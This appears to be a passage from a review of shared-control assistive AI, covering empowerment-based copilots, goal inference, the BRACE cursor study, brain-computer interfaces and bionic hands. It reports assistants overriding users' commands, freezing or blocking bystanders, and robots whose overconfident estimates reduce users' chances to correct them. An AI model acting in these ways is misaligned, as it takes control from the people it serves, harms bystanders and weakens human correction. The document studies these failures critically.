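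Four people then flew a real drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot had the pad's position but no information about the object. When people flew alone, they gave commands at a steady rate throughout. With the copilot, they turned the drone to face the object and then left the copilot to fly to the pad, so they sensibly relied on it for the part of the task it had information about. But Reddy and colleagues never deliberately made the copilot fail, so the test doesn't show whether people would have taken over from a faulty one.

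In both tests, the tolerance fell to zero whenever the person pressed no keys, which gave the copilot full control. The researchers had to add a key to the game for players who wanted the craft to do nothing. This default may suit a drone that would otherwise drift. But many power tools stop when the user lets go, and a fitter who releases a joystick to think may expect a robot arm to stop too.

The right tolerance also depends on the user. In simulations, a tolerance of about 0.5 worked best for pilots that reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key. A pilot that only signalled the direction of the landing site did best with a tolerance of 0, which left all the flying to the copilot.

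### Keeping options open

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) rewarded an assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens next. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path so that the person can walk. The robot would earn more reward for clearing the path.

Formally, empowerment is the information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world:

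information = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a fitter holds a panel in front of four empty frames, and each of four possible pushes sends it to a different frame. If all four pushes are equally likely, an observer has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where the panel will end up. Learning which push the fitter made removes that uncertainty, so the push carries 2 bits of information. If boxes block two of the frames and the panel is equally likely to reach either of the others, the push carries only 1 bit. A robot that moves the boxes brings this back to 2 bits without needing to know which frame the fitter prefers.

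Empowerment measures the fitter's real agency, so it depends on how reliably a push determines where the panel goes, as well as on how many frames are reachable. Suppose all four frames are open, but the arm ignores half of the fitter's pushes and picks a frame at random instead. The panel can still end up in any frame, but each push now carries only about 0.45 bits of information about which one.

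Du and colleagues tested this reward on 20 people who played *Lunar Lander* with two copilots, one trained with an empowerment bonus and one without. People landed successfully in 33% of attempts with the bonus and 17% without it (p < .0001). Both figures come from assisted play, so they don't show how much either copilot helped compared with playing alone.

In this study, people rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after a correction for asking seven questions (p = .175). Even with the bonus, people leaned towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful commands (4.5, against 5.35 without the bonus). Their comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but left them less control over moving left and right.

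The bonus may explain these comments. True empowerment takes too long to calculate while someone plays, so Du and colleagues had the software simulate ten random flights from each position and measure how widely they spread. The bonus therefore rewards positions from which the lander can reach many places, but it doesn't separate the player's influence over the lander from the copilot's.

When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere but a landed one can't, so a copilot that maximises options may prevent the landing the player wants. A workshop robot trained in the same way might interfere whenever a fitter tried to screw a panel to the wall, because a fixed panel can no longer be moved.

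Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the example of a family that has fewer options for holidays after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to stop the family from having the child. Committing to something usually means giving up alternatives, and people often value the commitment more.

The paper's method partly addresses this by measuring effective empowerment, the information carried by the actions a person actually tends to take. If the fitter uses only two of the four frames, and uses them equally often, keeping the other two open adds nothing to this measure. The paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. However, the proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is rarely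 true of fitters or families.

Effective empowerment also fails to distinguish options a person never uses from options they don't have. If a fitter always pushes left at a certain point, an observer learns nothing from seeing the push, so the measure is zero bits. It is zero whether the fitter could have pushed right or the arm would have blocked that move. An assistant trained on this measure therefore has no reason to protect an option that someone has never used but might need in an emergency.

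Myers and colleagues tested the method only with simulated people. In a cooking game set in a cramped kitchen, a simulated cook scored 91.3 with the new assistant, 39.2 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 69.3 with one that acted at random. In another kitchen, the assistant followed the cook's lead. It waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although finishing a different pot that was nearly full might have been quicker.

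### Help that gets in someone else's way

An assistant that protects one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander on small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

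| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost control: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Each figure is a share of 100 random layouts. The paper counts any loss of control, so the figures measure how often the bystander lost control, not how much. In some cases the assistant merely failed to help. For example, when a box trapped the bystander in a corner, the assistant left it there because moving it did nothing for the user, whereas an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it.

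The 96% figure is more worrying because freezing someone is active interference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from stopping them.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost control, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. In a workshop, someone would have to decide how to weigh a passing colleague's freedom to move against the fitter's convenience. The simulations don't show how to make that choice, and they involved no real people.

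### Leaving the robot unsure of the goal

In an assistance game, the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for this idea. The robot has to learn the person's goal from what they do, so a correction from the person disrupts the robot's plan but also provides evidence about the goal.

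Suppose a robot arm can place a panel in one of two frames. As in the earlier example, the right placement saves the fitter a minute and the wrong one loses four. If the software gives the left frame a probability of 90%, placing the panel there immediately saves an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 minutes. Pausing for the fitter to nudge the panel towards the frame they want takes 0.1 minutes. If the nudge is always clear, pausing saves 0.9 minutes overall, so the arm should wait. With this option, it should act alone only when its confidence is above 98%, rather than the earlier 80%. Letting the person decide can therefore be the better choice for an uncertain robot, even though its designers never gave it a rule about respecting agency.

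How much a correction counts depends on what the software assumes about people. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, guess the goal much as Dragan and Srinivasa did, but with an extra setting, β:

P(command | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost),

where the cost is how far the command departs from the best one for that goal, and β is how closely the software expects people to follow the best path. They set β at 10. Suppose the software gives a bottle 90% and a cup 10%, and the user's push has a cost that is 0.3 higher for the bottle. The push is then about 20 times as likely from someone who wants the cup, and the cup's probability jumps to 69%. With β at 1, it would rise only to 13%. A high β makes the software quick to accept a correction, but it also makes a slip of the hand look like a change of goal.

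Du and colleagues also found in simulation that an assistant that infers a person's goal can block the person from reaching it. A person stood in the centre of a grid with a block on each side, and the assistant could move the blocks. The assistant always succeeded when it chose between two possible goals and one was right. It succeeded 55% of the time when the right goal was missing from its list, and 50% when it treated every space as a possible goal. In the failures, it put a block on the person's real goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so nothing changed. An assistant that maximised empowerment always succeeded but took longer, averaging 4.8 steps compared with 2.6 for goal inference with two possible goals, one of them right. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an empowerment-maximising assistant would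 have moved the block.

Real people may stop correcting a robot for other reasons, such as complacency, tiredness or motor slacking. Suppose the software starts with a 50% chance that the fitter approves of a route, and is programmed to assume that a fitter who disapproved would push back 80% of the time. After three carries without a push, it calculates a 99% chance that the fitter approves, which is above the 98% at which the arm in the earlier example should stop waiting for a nudge. But if the fitter has stopped paying attention, the lack of a push is not evidence of approval, and the chance is still 50%. The fitter's over-reliance has made the robot's estimate too high, so the robot now gives the fitter fewer chances to correct it.

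Designers could allow for this. If the software assumed a 50% chance that the fitter had stopped checking altogether, three silent carries would raise its estimate only to about 66%, and it would keep waiting. The software could also ask the fitter now and then. Either way, designers have to estimate how often people stop paying attention, which is hard to measure.

### A cursor test with 12 people

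Farhadi and colleagues tested their own method, BRACE, on 12 people who used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. BRACE blends the user's command with the software's, like the confidence-based systems described earlier, but it learns how large the software's share should be from the probabilities of all possible goals and how close the obstacles are. During a typical attempt, the software's share rose from 0.28 to 0.74 as the user's goal became clearer.

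Everyone also worked without help, with a help level they set themselves, with Reddy and colleagues' minimal correction, and with a system called IDA, which intervenes only when it calculates that its own action is better than the user's.

| | No help | User sets the level | Minimal correction | IDA | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.1% | 86.8% | 89.8% | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Time (seconds) | 8.44 | 4.50 | 5.62 | 5.07 | 3.30 |
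| Path efficiency (higher is more direct) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

People succeeded less often when they set the level themselves than with any of the automatic systems, but they were faster than with minimal correction or IDA and took more direct paths. Adjusting the level while steering may have distracted them. Collier and colleagues suspected that the dial in their experiment had the same effect.

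The order of the averages is clearer than the size of the differences, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports an effect size of 1.28 standard deviations for success, but the averages and standard deviations in its results imply at least 2.8, even for the comparison with IDA. Also, unlike a robot, a cursor on a screen has no weight and can't hurt anyone.

Farhadi and colleagues write that BRACE reduces mental workload without taking over the user's agency. Users rated it highly for ease of use, flexibility and confidence, and the software's low share of control at the start leaves them room to choose. But neither shows whether people felt that they caused the cursor's movement, or could have changed it once the software's share reached 0.74. Success, speed and path efficiency don't measure reliance either, because an attentive user and one who goes along with a correct guess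 can score the same. The interface also showed people which goal the software had inferred and how much it was helping. The researchers attribute much of the satisfaction with BRACE to this display, so the learned blending may not explain all of it. A few participants still preferred to work without help.

### Copilots for brain signals and bionic hands

This kind of help matters most to people who can give only weak or noisy commands. A brain-computer interface translates brain activity into commands for a cursor or a robot arm. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system with an AI copilot that infers what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. The system detects electrical signals from outside the skull, so the user doesn't need surgery.

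According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, healthy participants reached targets with a cursor at 2.1 times the rate when the copilot helped them, and one paralysed participant did so at 3.9 times the rate. The paralysed participant also used a robot arm to pick up and place blocks. He or she succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot and couldn't finish the task without it.

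These are large gains, but all the figures measure performance, and those for paralysis come from one participant. When someone can't do a task alone, a high success rate with a copilot doesn't show how much of the result they decided. A useful test would be to have the user choose the block that the copilot ranks as the least likely target, and record how often the arm picks it up. An earlier paper, *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, came closer to this test. Two people with tetraplegia moved objects more successfully when software helped them grasp. One of them also tried a task with several objects, and lifted one of two that were close together.

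The researchers had a practical reason to focus on performance. In the abstract published with their dataset, *Data* (2025), they argue that a brain-computer interface must perform well enough to strongly outweigh its costs and risks. Lee, one of the researchers, also uses "autonomy" to mean more than control over each movement. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), he describes it as doing daily tasks without constant help from caregivers. Someone could gain a great deal of autonomy in this sense while a copilot controls most of the arm's path, as long as they still choose what the arm picks up.

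A bionic hand can share control of a grip in a similar way. *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy* (2025) explains that users get too little touch information from a prosthesis, so they often judge grip force by sight and sound. It studies a hand that responds to slipping by itself. In *A Semi-Autonomous Hierarchical Control Framework for Prosthetic Hands*, an automatic controller works out the movement the user intends, which relieves the user of much of the planning. The user's muscle signals then help set the force, so the user keeps some control over how hard the hand squeezes.

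Such a hand could still take over at the wrong moment. When someone takes a cup from the user, the cup slides through the fingers much as it does when it slips, so the hand might tighten just as the user wants to let go. Minimal correction wouldn't prevent this if the software rated letting go as the worst action.

Delaying the hand's response until about when the user would react might preserve more of their sense of agency, as it did in the slip-recovery experiment described earlier. But that delay is about 400 milliseconds, and a glass that has slipped free falls almost 80 cm in that time.
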